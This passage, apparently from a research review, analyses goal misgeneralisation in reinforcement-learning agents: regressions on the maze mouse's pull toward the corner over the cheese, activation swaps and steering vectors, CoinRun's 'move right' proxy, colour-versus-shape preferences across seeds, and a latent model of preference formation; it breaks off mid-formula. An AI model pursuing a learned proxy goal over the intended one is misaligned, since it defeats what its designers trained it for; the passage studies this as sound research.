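Cheese that is far away in a straight line is usually also a long walk away. In the mazes with decision squares, the two distances from the decision square to the cheese had a correlation of 0.886. This correlation, called multicollinearity, makes it hard to tell which distance matters.

The usual measure is the variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features account for. For these two distances, R² is about 0.886² = 0.785, so the factor is about 4.7, which means the variance of each coefficient is nearly five times what it would be if the features were unrelated. Values above 4 are a conventional warning sign. With all six features in the equation, the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and from the cheese to the block each had a factor of about 108. Those two are almost the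 same measurement, so raising one coefficient and lowering the other hardly changes the equation's predictions.

Mini and colleagues therefore paid more attention to the signs of the coefficients than to their sizes. Each of the six features had a negative coefficient when it was alone in the equation. With all six together, the accuracy was 84.1%, but the number of steps from the cheese to the corner square had a coefficient of +1.142. This coefficient was probably compensating for an excessively negative one elsewhere, rather than showing that the mouse prefers cheese many steps from the corner. Across 2,000 random splits of the data, only the coefficients of the three features in the final equation never changed sign.

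The published figures conflict for one of these three. In the equation with all six features, the paper gives +0.523 for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, while an earlier forum post by members of the team gives −0.523. The other five coefficients are identical. The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint, because the paper lists this feature among those that kept their sign. The sign matters because the most surprising claim about the mouse depends on this coefficient being negative.

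Dropping one feature at a time also has a weakness, because it understates the value of features that can largely replace each other. The two distances from the decision square together add about five percentage points of accuracy to the 77.3% that the distance from cheese to corner gives alone. Yet each seems to be worth less than one point when it is dropped by itself.

### Path length and straight-line distance

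A separate effect of straight-line distance matters because an agent that plans by travel time would not show it. Suppose a planner assigns fixed values to the cheese and the corner, and discounts each by the time needed to reach it. If the cheese is just behind a wall, two squares away in a straight line but 20 steps away on foot, the planner treats it like any other cheese 20 steps away. The mouse sees the whole maze at once, so it has the information to do the same. If it is more attracted to the cheese behind the wall than to other cheese 20 steps away, it is responding to how close the cheese looks.

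Even the effect of path length is hard to explain by discounting. With the discount factor used in training, 20 extra steps reduce the value of the cheese by only about 2%. This could change the decision of a planner that valued the cheese and the corner almost equally, but not that of a planner with a clear preference.

Editing mazes by hand gives better evidence than the regression, because an edit can change one distance and keep the others fixed. When Mini and colleagues lengthened the walk from the decision square to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the mouse became far less likely to head for the cheese. Two of their examples illustrate the effect of the distance from cheese to corner. In one maze, the mouse detoured four squares to reach cheese far along its route, while in another it ignored cheese near the start that was only two squares out of its way.

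The evidence that the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese matters is weaker. Edits that change only this distance are hard to make, and the few that the team tried gave mixed results. The forum post reports that in a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving this feature out did not reduce accuracy. Mini and colleagues suspect that the effect is real but are more cautious about it than about path length, which seems about right.

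A single formula may still describe what the mouse is pursuing. For example, the mouse might value being near the corner at every step and value the cheese as a bonus, without having learned that getting the cheese ends the episode. It would then favour cheese near the corner, because it could collect that cheese without spending long away from the corner. This would not explain an effect of how close the cheese looks from the fork, so the case against this explanation depends heavily on the coefficient for that effect, which is the least certain of the three.

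### The same regression on thirteen mice

Running the regression on the mice from Langosco and colleagues' sweep of cheese regions could in principle show how the rewards changed the mice's tendencies. Mini and colleagues ran it on the mice trained with regions of size 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each. They left out sizes 1 and 2 because those mice never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5×5 block.

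The coefficient for the distance from cheese to corner does not shrink steadily towards zero as the region widens. It should if the coefficients measured the pull of the corner, because a mouse that has found cheese in many places should be less affected by where the cheese is. The coefficient is −1.935 at size 3, −1.278 at size 5, −2.075 at size 10, −1.212 at size 11, −2.286 at size 13 and −1.726 at size 15. The average is −1.59 over sizes 3 to 8 and −1.74 over sizes 10 to 15, so if anything the dependence grew slightly, even though the mice found randomly placed cheese more often as the region widened.

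Noise may explain part of this, since there was only one mouse per size and the samples were small. The mouse from the 5×5 region appears in both analyses. Its coefficients for step distance and straight-line distance from the decision square were −0.577 and −0.516 in the large sample but −0.348 and −0.745 in the small one, so their order of importance reversed even though the network was the same.

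The more basic problem is that a coefficient doesn't measure how often a tendency wins. It measures how sharply the choice changes with distance. Take two imaginary mice that both have a coefficient of −1.7, one with an intercept of 0 and the other with an intercept of 3:

| | Gets cheese at average distance from corner | Gets cheese one standard deviation further away |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept 0 | 50% | 15% |
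| Intercept 3 | 95% | 79% |

The second mouse has a far stronger cheese tendency, but the coefficient doesn't reflect this. Wider regions may have raised the intercept without changing the slope, which would explain why success rates improved while the coefficients stayed flat. This is a guess, because the figures for the thirteen mice don't include intercepts. A better summary for a sweep would be the distance at which a mouse takes the cheese half the time, because it depends on both the intercept and the slope. In the example, this is the average distance for the first mouse and about 1.8 standard deviations above the average for the second. If measured in squares, it would also be comparable across mice.

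The signs of the coefficients are more informative than their sizes. The number of steps to the cheese had a negative coefficient in all thirteen mice, as did the distance from the cheese to the corner. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese had a negative coefficient in nine mice, a coefficient of exactly zero in three, and a positive one in the mouse from the 14×14 region. So how close the cheese looks affects most of these mice, but not all of them.

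### Channels that track the cheese

An agent's behaviour shows which tendency prevailed but not why. Mini and colleagues looked for the cause about halfway through the network, where its activations (the numbers it computes from the picture) form 128 grids of 16×16, called channels. They inspected these visually and found eleven whose high values followed the cheese around the maze.

Researchers tested whether the mouse used these eleven channels by replacing their activations in one maze with those from a second maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the locations differ, the mouse should act as if the cheese were where it is in the second maze.

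Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The difference shows that the channels influence the choice through the cheese's location, though the 11% shows that they also carry other information.

A second version of the test gave much smaller numbers. Averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, swaps changed the action probabilities by 1.26% with random cheese locations and by 0.88% with the same location. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The two versions are compatible because most squares are in corridors with only one sensible way to go, whereas at a decision square a small influence can change which way the agent goes. A measure of internal influence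 therefore means little without knowing where researchers took it, since the 40% alone would make the channels seem very powerful and the 1.26% alone would make them seem nearly irrelevant.

The researchers also edited the activations directly. Setting one of the 32,768 values in channel 55 to +5.5 was often enough to send the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. They scored this with the normalised path probability, the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the way to a target. They removed the cheese, aimed the mouse at every square in turn and averaged the results. In 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels.

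These scores are probabilities per step, so the difference is larger than it looks. The mouse would follow a whole ten-step route 1.3% of the time if each step had a probability of 0.647, and 2.6% of the time if each had a probability of 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The edits also worked less well for targets further from the path to the corner, because the mouse still had its old tendency to go there.

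The score of 0.647 measures how far someone can steer the mouse through channel 55, not how strongly cheese attracts it in an ordinary maze. The researchers tuned the size of the edit to get the largest effect, whereas in normal operation the channel's value at the cheese is only about 0.6.

The channels that follow the cheese may represent only its location, leaving later layers to determine how much that matters. Another of the team's experiments provides some evidence for this. They computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without the cheese when the mouse is at its starting square, and subtracted it from the activations at every later step. The median probability of taking the cheese path at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes. If the vector represented a desire for cheese, adding it should have made the mouse more likely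 to pursue the cheese, but adding it had no effect. The vector also worked in other mazes only when their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. Subtracting it seems mostly to hide the cheese at that spot from the network.

A similar vector for the top-right corner had the opposite asymmetry. Adding it made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. Edits like these can show that a signal affects behaviour, but they don't put the two tendencies on a common scale.

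### A push upwards

Signals near the end of the network look more like instructions than locations. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* examines channel 121 in the last convolutional layer, where high values mean roughly "go up". When the cheese was in the top-right block, as in training, a high value almost always meant the way to the cheese was up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95% of mazes with a high value, but this usually took it away from the cheese.

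At decision squares outside the training conditions, a high value in the matching channel for "go right" went with a move to the right in 98% of mazes. Right was the way to the cheese in 33% and to the corner in 65%. In training, the cheese and the corner had nearly always been in the same direction, so reward could strengthen the same signal for both.

With channel 121 set to zero, the mouse found the cheese in 52% of 1,000 mazes, up from 40%. The cheese was always in the bottom-right corner, so going up was rarely useful. In 15.7% of the mazes, the modified mouse found the cheese and the original did not. The reverse happened in 3.5%.

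This edit removed a push in another direction, so the mouse took the cheese more often even though the edit did not make cheese more attractive. The same ambiguity affects every conflict test, including those in a sweep. If a new reward distribution raises the share of mazes in which the mouse takes the cheese, the cheese tendency may have grown, or the corner tendency may have shrunk. Tests that involve only one of the two tendencies can help separate these cases. In a maze without cheese, for example, researchers can measure how consistently the mouse heads for the corner.

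### How far the influence of the cheese reaches

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* reports a test of this kind in a 15×15 maze with no inner walls. Without cheese, the same mouse clearly preferred the upper right when it was near the edges and corners, but had no distinct preference in the middle. The corner tendency, which looks strong in ordinary mazes, may therefore depend partly on having walls and corridors to follow.

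Adding cheese changed the mouse's behaviour near the cheese but had little effect further away. The author suspected that the network lost information about distant cheese at some point in its processing, and tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a layer's activations. But given enough activations, probes could detect whether there was cheese in the maze from every layer, with near-perfect accuracy in most layers and about 90% at the final output. A successful probe is therefore poor evidence of a strong tendency, because the information can be present even when the mouse acts as if there were no cheese.

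Another measurement was more closely related to the behaviour. The author put the cheese in the bottom-left corner, moved the mouse away from it along the diagonal and recorded how much the cheese changed the activations at each position. In the early layers, this effect hardly varied with distance. In the later layers, it was largest when the mouse was next to the cheese and had mostly faded by about four squares along the diagonal.

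The test cannot show whether walking distance or straight-line distance matters, because both grow in proportion as the mouse moves away along the diagonal. Four squares along it is eight steps on foot and about 5.7 squares in a straight line. The bottom left is also the furthest point from the training region, where the regression suggests the pull would be weakest, so cheese near the top right may well attract the mouse from further away. The study covers only one network, in empty mazes unlike any it had trained on.

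Still, the distance from which the mouse responds to cheese may depend on where the cheese was placed in training. Two squares in a 5×5 block are at most four apart along the diagonal, so this is about the range over which training could have reinforced the cheese tendency separately from the corner tendency. If this explains the reach, mice trained with cheese in a 10×10 or 15×15 region should respond to it from further away. The reach may instead come from the network's convolutional layers, which combine information from neighbouring parts of the picture and pass it only a short distance at a time. In that case, the reach should be about the same whatever the size of the region. Mice already trained with these larger regions could be used to compare the two explanations.

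## How to test for the influence of architecture and initialisation

Comparing mice from different cheese regions tests the influence of the rewards. To test the influence of the network, a researcher can reverse the experiment by training every agent on the same reward distribution and changing one other part of the set-up:

| What changes | What it means if the tendency changes too | What could confuse the result |
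|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The rewards left the tendency open and chance settled it | One seed often controls several chance elements |
| Network | The architecture favours one tendency | Networks may also differ in size, memory or inputs |
| Input encoding | The tendency depends on how easily the network can read a feature | The new encoding may add or remove information |
| Training algorithm | The way rewards become updates matters | Some algorithms also change the training levels |

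Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed only the encoding when they used six identical layers for the dish. When they tested regret-based methods, they changed both the algorithm and the training levels, so the success of those methods can't be attributed to the algorithm alone.

A tendency that survives all four changes probably comes from the rewards, but it could also come from a bias that all the tested networks share. Such a bias is hard to rule out for the maze and CoinRun agents, which all used convolutional networks and learned by PPO.

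### The yellow line and the yellow gem

In the best-studied case, the maze with the yellow line, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line in 89% of 102 tests, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Other training runs with different seeds gave the same result, so these networks seemed to favour colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking each picture from 512×512 to 64×64 pixels before the agent saw it erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. If the two objects vanish independently, an agent with no preference that takes whichever object it can see would see only the gem in 40% of tests, only the line in 10%, and both or neither in the other 50%. It would reach the gem first in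 that 40% plus half of the other 50%, or about 65% of tests. The 89% is still well above this, but it is weaker evidence of a preference than it seemed.

They then built a simpler version with 5×5 mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours that never vanished. Training an agent took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new mazes and recorded how often it reached a given object first. To check skill, they also recorded the average episode length, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one that moves at random.

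As in CoinRun, the chance baseline came from an invisible object, which agents stepped on about 20% of the time on their way to the yellow line. A score of 80% therefore already represents a full preference, and a score of 20% can mean that the agent ignores the object.

The first 100 agents differed only in their random seed. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several equally skilled agents had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. When the line was blue, some agents lost much of their skill.

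These results make more sense in terms of what the network receives, which is three separate grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in red and green and zero in blue, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. On a black background, the tests then look like this:

| Channel the agent relies on | Red line and yellow gem | Green line and yellow gem |
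|---|---|---|
| Red | Both visible | Only the gem visible |
| Green | Only the gem visible | Both visible |

With the original textured backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were very different. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the textures were the cause, because their colours are not spread evenly over the three colour channels. When they trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds, the results for the two colours were much more alike. Given a red line and a green line, about as many agents preferred red as preferred green, and many had no strong preference, even though all had been trained with the same kind of reward.

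If the channel explains the original result, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Regressing the gem preference on the channel preference gave an R² of 0.56, so the channel preference accounts for a little over half of the variation between agents. Sampling noise can explain little of the rest, since testing each agent on 1,000 mazes gives a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, which the channel explanation does not predict.

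Shape probably explains part of the remainder. An agent that relies on the green channel sees a green line and a yellow gem as equally bright, so if it reliably chooses the line, it is presumably responding to the shape. The researchers also trained 100 agents on a red line against black, where only one channel was available, and expected them all to behave alike. But when tested with a yellow line and a red gem, these agents split about evenly too. Perhaps some had learned the shape and others had learned to avoid anything containing green, but nobody seems to have tested this.

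The team also trained 512 agents on a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and looked for outliers in their behaviour across 11 tests. Only one skilled agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were of a single pure colour. One case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.005% to 1.1%. If the rate is 1 in 500, an experimenter who trains 100 agents has an 82% chance of seeing no such case.

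An unusual result found by searching thousands of scores may not recur on new levels, so it should be retested there. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) shows this risk in image classifiers. Seeds that did well on one test set of handwritten digits also did well on another, with a correlation of at least 96.6%, but for pictures of frost on Mars the correlation was as low as 31.1%.

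### Separating the parts of a seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's seed set both the starting weights and the training levels, so the scatter in their results doesn't isolate the effect of initialisation from other sources of chance. An agent might rely on green because its starting weights happened to respond to green, or because the line in its early mazes happened to lie on reddish textures. The agents still split when the backgrounds were black, even though the layout of a maze favours neither colour. This makes the second explanation less likely and is evidence, though not proof, that the starting weights are responsible.

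To isolate the effect of initialisation, a programmer can use separate random seeds for the starting weights, the selection and order of training levels, the sampling of actions, and the shuffling of experience into batches. They can then train a hundred agents, changing only the seed for the starting weights. Repeating a few runs with identical seeds would show whether the hardware adds any variation.

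*GzDRL* (2026) comes close to this design with a simulated hovering task in which the simulator's seed stayed fixed across all runs. The learning curves of five PPO runs with the same learning seed coincided, while those of five runs with different learning seeds varied widely. However, the experiment measured performance rather than preferences, and a learning seed usually controls the random actions as well as the starting weights.

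Reinforcement learning makes it hard to isolate the effect of initialisation, even when every agent trains on the same list of mazes. Agents with different starting weights move differently from the first step, so they get different experience. The effect of initialisation includes this difference in experience, which a researcher can't remove without changing how the agents learn.

Varying one source while fixing the others at a single value is also risky. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final error of small language models had a standard deviation between runs of 0.0082 when both starting weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order varied. The corresponding variances are 6.7, 5.8 and 5.2 hundred-thousandths. If the two sources acted separately, the last two variances would add up to the first, but they add up to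 11.0.

The excess of 4.3 is an estimate of the interaction, which both single-source experiments include. If so, about 63% of the variance comes from particular combinations of weights and order, 23% from the weights alone and 14% from the order alone. These shares are very uncertain, with only five models per condition. But *The FID Lottery* (2026) found a similar overlap in an image generator. Varying only the starting weights reproduced 67% of the full standard deviation, varying only the data order 51%, and varying only the training noise 77%. The squares of these add up to about 130%. So the share of variance due to initialisation may have no single value. A grid of 10 sets of starting weights by 10 sets of levels also needs 100 agents, and would be more informative than 100 agents that differ only in their weights.

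Chance can affect both a network's error and the rule it follows. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify strings of brackets. In training, every string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. Strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers but are not properly nested, show which rule it learned. Each configuration had five sets of starting weights and three data orders. Starting weights and data order mattered about equally, and in the most extreme cases changing either one moved the score on strings like "))((" by more than 90 percentage points. These networks learned from labelled examples, not rewards, but no comparable experiment seems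 to exist for the maze agents.

### Changing the network

Li and colleagues also compared architectures on the same strings. Of the 270 Transformers, 66 followed the counting rule perfectly. Of those 66, 61 had one layer, none had two, and five had three. The number of attention heads per layer made no significant difference. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time, always came closer to the nesting rule. The training data were the same, so the architecture mattered, although the LSTMs were also larger, with about 250,000 weights compared with 53,000 to 153,000 for the Transformers.

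Such side differences can account for most of an apparent effect of architecture. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained agents to find a red ball in a small grid that they could see only in part. On new maps, an LSTM agent succeeded 95.0% of the time and a small network without memory 61.9%. Episodes ended after 32 steps and the reward shrank with time, but only the LSTM could count steps. When the small network received the step number as an extra input, its success rate rose to 90.7%.

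Reveron-Fonseca added the changes one at a time. Of the 34-point gap, extra width accounted for 9%, the step number for 78% and everything else about the LSTM for 13%. The experiment measured skill, but the same confounds could affect comparisons of tendencies. If the mouse took the cheese more often with a new architecture, the cause might be a sharper input image rather than the architecture itself. A fair comparison uses the same inputs and, as far as possible, the same number of weights.

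### Actor and critic

The critic and the actor (the part that chooses the actions) can be compared within a single agent. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent, the two shared their convolutional layers and learned from the same levels and rewards. The researchers tested the agent in levels where it could walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. The actor continued to the right and through the wall in all 114 cases, whereas an actor that followed the critic's estimates would have stopped just before the wall or come back.

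The same rewards produced two proxies, "be at the wall" in the critic and "move right" in the actor. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the two have different inductive biases. That may be true, but they are also trained for different tasks. The critic predicts the return, which depends on how close the reward is, and the wall is a good sign of that. The actor only has to choose an action, and in CoinRun the right choice is nearly always to move right.

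Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, provide evidence that the different jobs of the actor and critic affect what their networks represent. They trained PPO agents on the same family of games and gave the actor and critic separate networks. Compared with a shared network, the actor's network carried 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, and the critic's carried 35% more. Information about which action the agent had just taken rose by 23% in the actor's network and fell by 48% in the critic's. They also found that a separate critic influences which experience the agent collects, so its errors can affect the actor.

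In practice, the critic's estimates are therefore a poor guide to what the agent will do. It would also be useful to train a CoinRun agent without a critic, using a plain average of past rewards as the baseline. If that agent also walked through the wall, the high value the critic assigns to the wall would seem irrelevant to the actor's tendency.

### Why a network might favour one feature

Simplicity bias is the most general explanation. Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function, and simple functions usually have far more such settings than complicated functions do. A search through the weights is therefore more likely to find a simple function. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes this as a bias toward simple functions that exists even before training.

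*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) used small image classifiers to investigate how much of this is due to the architecture and how much to the training algorithm. For networks that fit all the training images, it estimated how many settings of the weights led to each level of accuracy on new images. The most common level is what someone would typically get by trying random weights until some fitted. Ordinary training did better than this, but its advantage generally shrank as the number of training images rose from 30 to 600. The architecture therefore seems to matter more, relative to the training algorithm, when there is more data. It is unclear whether this extends to reinforcement learning, where the data depend on what the agent does.

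The term "simplicity bias" is imprecise because "simple" has no agreed meaning. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several non-equivalent measures, including how rapidly the output varies with the input and how many straight-line pieces make up the function. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, should favour simple solutions, but in Li and colleagues' experiment it pushed Transformers with one or three layers towards counting and those with two layers towards nesting. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney and Jiang, 2025) traces the bias to the ReLU activation, a standard component, and shows that replacing it can change the bias.

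An explanation that calls whatever the network learned "simple" is circular. To avoid this, a researcher would have to choose a measure of simplicity first and then use it to predict what the network will prefer. On most measures, brightness in one channel is simpler than a diagonal shape, which fits the yellow line results. But simplicity doesn't explain a preference for red over green.

Shortcut learning is a narrower idea, in which a network relies on a feature that predicts success in training but fails elsewhere. A proxy goal is much the same thing for an agent, and the coin-runner fits this description well. However, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that the field has no unified formal definition of a shortcut, and that deciding whether a feature is one requires comparing it with another feature. A shortcut is easy to identify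 after the agent has failed. Yang and colleagues made the idea more predictive by finding that their language model formed shortcuts more readily when the meaning of the cue matched the tool. This probably reflects what the model had learned before reward training began.

Underspecification means that the training data do not determine which of several equally successful solutions a network will learn. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) concludes that a significant difference between two medical imaging models may mean little if two seeds of the same model can also differ significantly. The split between red and green lines is a clear example of underspecification. But underspecification predicts only that agents may differ, so it can't explain why most of the first 100 agents preferred the gem to the red line. Something must have made that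 solution more common, and the uneven colours of the backgrounds are a good candidate.

The explanation most relevant to the yellow-line test is that convolutional networks have a built-in preference for shape or, in a rival version, for texture. The maze agents are evidence against any simple version, since those trained on yellow lines mostly followed colour while Brown and Young's followed shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also criticise the usual test, which combines the shape of one object with the texture of another and checks which object the network recognises. The test often spread the texture over the whole picture, including the background, which gave texture an unfair advantage.

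One study removed one kind of information from images at a time. A standard convolutional network kept 80% of its accuracy with texture smoothed out and 83% with overall shape disrupted, but only 28% with local shape disrupted, such as the outlines of parts. The same architecture kept 62% with local shape disrupted when it was trained with a modern recipe. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite images more on texture. Much of the architecture's supposed bias therefore depends on the training.

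This criticism also applies to the conflict tests of maze agents. Burgert and colleagues argue that a network may choose the more salient feature in a conflict, even if it relies heavily on the other feature in normal conditions. An agent that prefers a yellow gem to a red line might still be slow to find a yellow object that isn't a line. Testing each agent with a single object, and changing only the object's colour or only its shape, would show how much the agent relies on each feature.

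### Crossing rewards, architectures and seeds

All of these experiments vary the network or the seed under one reward distribution, while a sweep varies the rewards and keeps the network and seed fixed. Neither can show whether the effect of the rewards is larger than the differences between seeds. It may not be in *Why2Speak* (2026), which trained a model with two reward objectives and measured how strongly the resulting behaviour depended on the model's reasoning. Three seeds with one objective gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and three with the other gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The averages differ by 0.056, but the seeds within the first group differ by up to 0.18. With one seed per objective, an experimenter could have found stronger dependence on reasoning under either objective.

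A crossed design trains every architecture on every reward distribution with several seeds. The numbers below are invented to show how the analysis works. They represent the percentage of conflict tests in which a mouse takes the cheese, for two architectures with three sets of starting weights each:

| Invented example | No distinguishing levels | 1% distinguishing | 10% distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|
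| Architecture A, weights 1 | 5 | 15 | 85 |
| Architecture A, weights 2 | 10 | 45 | 80 |
| Architecture A, weights 3 | 15 | 60 | 90 |
| Architecture B, weights 4 | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Architecture B, weights 5 | 30 | 85 | 80 |
| Architecture B, weights 6 | 40 | 85 | 85 |

Each set of starting weights is used with all three reward distributions, so comparisons between rewards use the same six starting points. The two architectures can't share starting weights because their weights have different shapes, and giving both "seed 1" would not make their starting weights comparable. They can and should use the same mazes.

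The analysis divides up the total squared deviation from the overall average, which is 55. The three columns average 20, 60 and 85, so they deviate by −35, +5 and +30. The squares of these add up to 2,150, and with six agents in each column, the rewards contribute 12,900. The same procedure gives the other rows:

| Source (invented example) | Squared deviation | Share | Share without the first column |
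|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 12,900 | 74% | 34% |
| Architecture | 1,800 | 10% | 22% |
| Interaction of rewards and architecture | 1,200 | 7% | 22% |
| Starting weights | 750 | 4% | 12% |
| Interaction of rewards and weights, plus test noise | 800 | 5% | 12% |

The last column repeats the calculation using only the agents with 1% and 10% distinguishing levels. The agents themselves are unchanged, but the rewards' share falls from 74% to 34% because the range of rewards is narrower.

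The first table shows an interaction between architecture and the share of distinguishing levels. With 10% distinguishing levels, both architectures average 85%. With 1%, architecture A averages 40% and B averages 80%. In this example, architecture mainly affects how much contrary experience an agent needs before it stops pursuing the proxy.

Small shares need caution because noise alone produces some squared deviation. Given the variation in the bottom row, we would expect about 400 of the 750 attributed to starting weights even if the weights had no consistent effect. The evidence on architecture is also weaker than 18 agents might suggest, because each architecture has only three sets of starting weights. All three of B's averages (60, 65 and 70) are above all three of A's (35, 45 and 55), but chance alone would separate the two groups this completely, in one direction or the other, in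 one experiment out of ten.

How many seeds would be enough? Reveron-Fonseca uses a standard formula for paired comparisons, which for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference comes to

number of seeds = 7.85 × variance of the difference between seeds / (size of the difference)²

If the difference between two reward distributions varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a true difference of 10 points takes 18 seeds, and detecting 5 points takes 71. In the red-ball task, the equivalent figures were 11 and 43. When each agent was only classified as having learned the task or not, detecting a 10-point difference took 93 seeds. Replaying the same trained networks with new random draws changed this classification for 8 of 30 LSTM agents. Experimenters should therefore record how often each agent takes the cheese instead of classifying agents as "misgeneralised"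 or "not misgeneralised".

Variance can also be a misleading summary. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 control tasks, and the scores were compatible with a bell curve in only about 32% of cases. In one task, 30% of PPO runs failed completely, and these runs fell outside the usual range of one standard deviation around the average. If a tenth of the mice trained on some reward distribution ignored the cheese entirely, the seed could still account for only a small share of the variance.

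## How to predict an agent's preferences from its training history

A crossed design can show how much of a tendency comes from the rewards and how much from the network, but only for reward schemes that someone has already tried. Predicting the result of an untried scheme requires a model that includes both influences. Brown and Young built one in 2026. It takes the list of objects that an agent earned reward for reaching, in order, and outputs the probability that the agent will choose one new object over another.

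### Mazes, objects and histories

The mazes are 8×8 grids in which each square is a wall with probability 0.2. Mazes with a sealed-off open square are discarded, so the agent can always reach every open square. The goal is a cross, a plus, a diamond or a ring, drawn in red, blue or black, which makes 12 possible goal objects. The agent and the goal start on random open squares, so these agents, unlike the mouse, could not do well by heading for a particular place and had to rely on colour or shape.

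Some agents trained on a single goal, while others trained on one goal and then another, keeping their weights from the first stage. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that was not the goal. All 298 agents used PPO and the same convolutional network of 4.8 million weights.

Each test maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added one new colour (green) and two new shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond), which gave 4 × 6 = 24 test objects and 276 possible pairs. They tested every agent on every pair and recorded how often it reached each object and how often it reached neither. For an agent trained on red crosses, a choice between a blue cross and a red ring tests whether it favours the shape or the colour it was trained on.

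### From choices to scores

With 276 results per agent, some summary is necessary. Brown and Young used Elo scores, which were invented for ranking chess players. Each object gets one number for each agent, and the difference between two numbers gives the odds:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400))

When two objects have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen over the other. A lead of 100 points raises an object's chance to 64%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%. "Neither" is also an option, with its score fixed at zero, so the agent would usually leave an object with a negative score alone.

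One score per object could not represent an agent's preferences if it preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. To check for such cycles, Brown and Young fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of its pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near ties (differences under 10 percentage points), the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. The predicted probabilities were off by about 9 percentage points on average. So most of these preferences fit on a single scale, but the scores average over how far away each object was, and the regressions on the mouse suggest that distance can matter a lot.

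A feature's score is the average score of all test objects that have it. Each colour appears on six objects and each shape on four.

### What the agents came to prefer

Shape generally had more influence than colour, and the cross had the most influence. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. As with the yellow lines, the rewards favoured neither colour nor shape. Black had the lowest score of any feature. The maze walls are also black, so the low score probably reflects the task more than the network.

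Agents kept preferences they learned from early goals. One agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue and diamonds at the end. To check that this held generally, Brown and Young compared agents whose training histories were identical except for one feature of the first goal. After the second stage, the agents whose first goal had included the feature valued it much more than the others did, even though it was no longer rewarded.

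When an agent trained on two goals in sequence, its preference for a feature they shared grew stronger at the new feature's expense. An agent that already sought red objects and then trained on red crosses ended up with a stronger preference for red and a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on red crosses. So order matters when goals share a feature, because the feature introduced second is at a disadvantage. When the goals shared no features, swapping their order made no strong difference.

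The learning curves fit this account. When the goal changed, reward usually dropped and then quickly recovered. In some histories it did not drop, because the new goal had a feature the agent was already pursuing.

Agents trained on a greater variety of features pursued more of the test objects, though on average they still ignored most of them.

### The latent policy gradient

Brown and Young's model replaces the 4.8 million weights with ten latent variables, *w*, and simulates how training would change these variables. It is called "latent policy gradient" because it applies a policy-gradient update to the latent variables instead of the weights.

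Describe an object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and 0 everywhere else. Its value to the agent is

v = φ · S*w*

where S, the salience matrix, is a 10×10 table that is the same for every agent. Its diagonal entries mainly control how quickly the agent comes to value each feature. The other entries allow training on one feature to raise or lower the value of another, which Brown and Young call feature confusion and also found in the test results. The value is linear in the features, so a red cross is worth exactly as much as red plus cross.

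With one object in the maze, the model gives the probability of going to it as p = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)). Simulated training then increases

J = p + τ × h(p)

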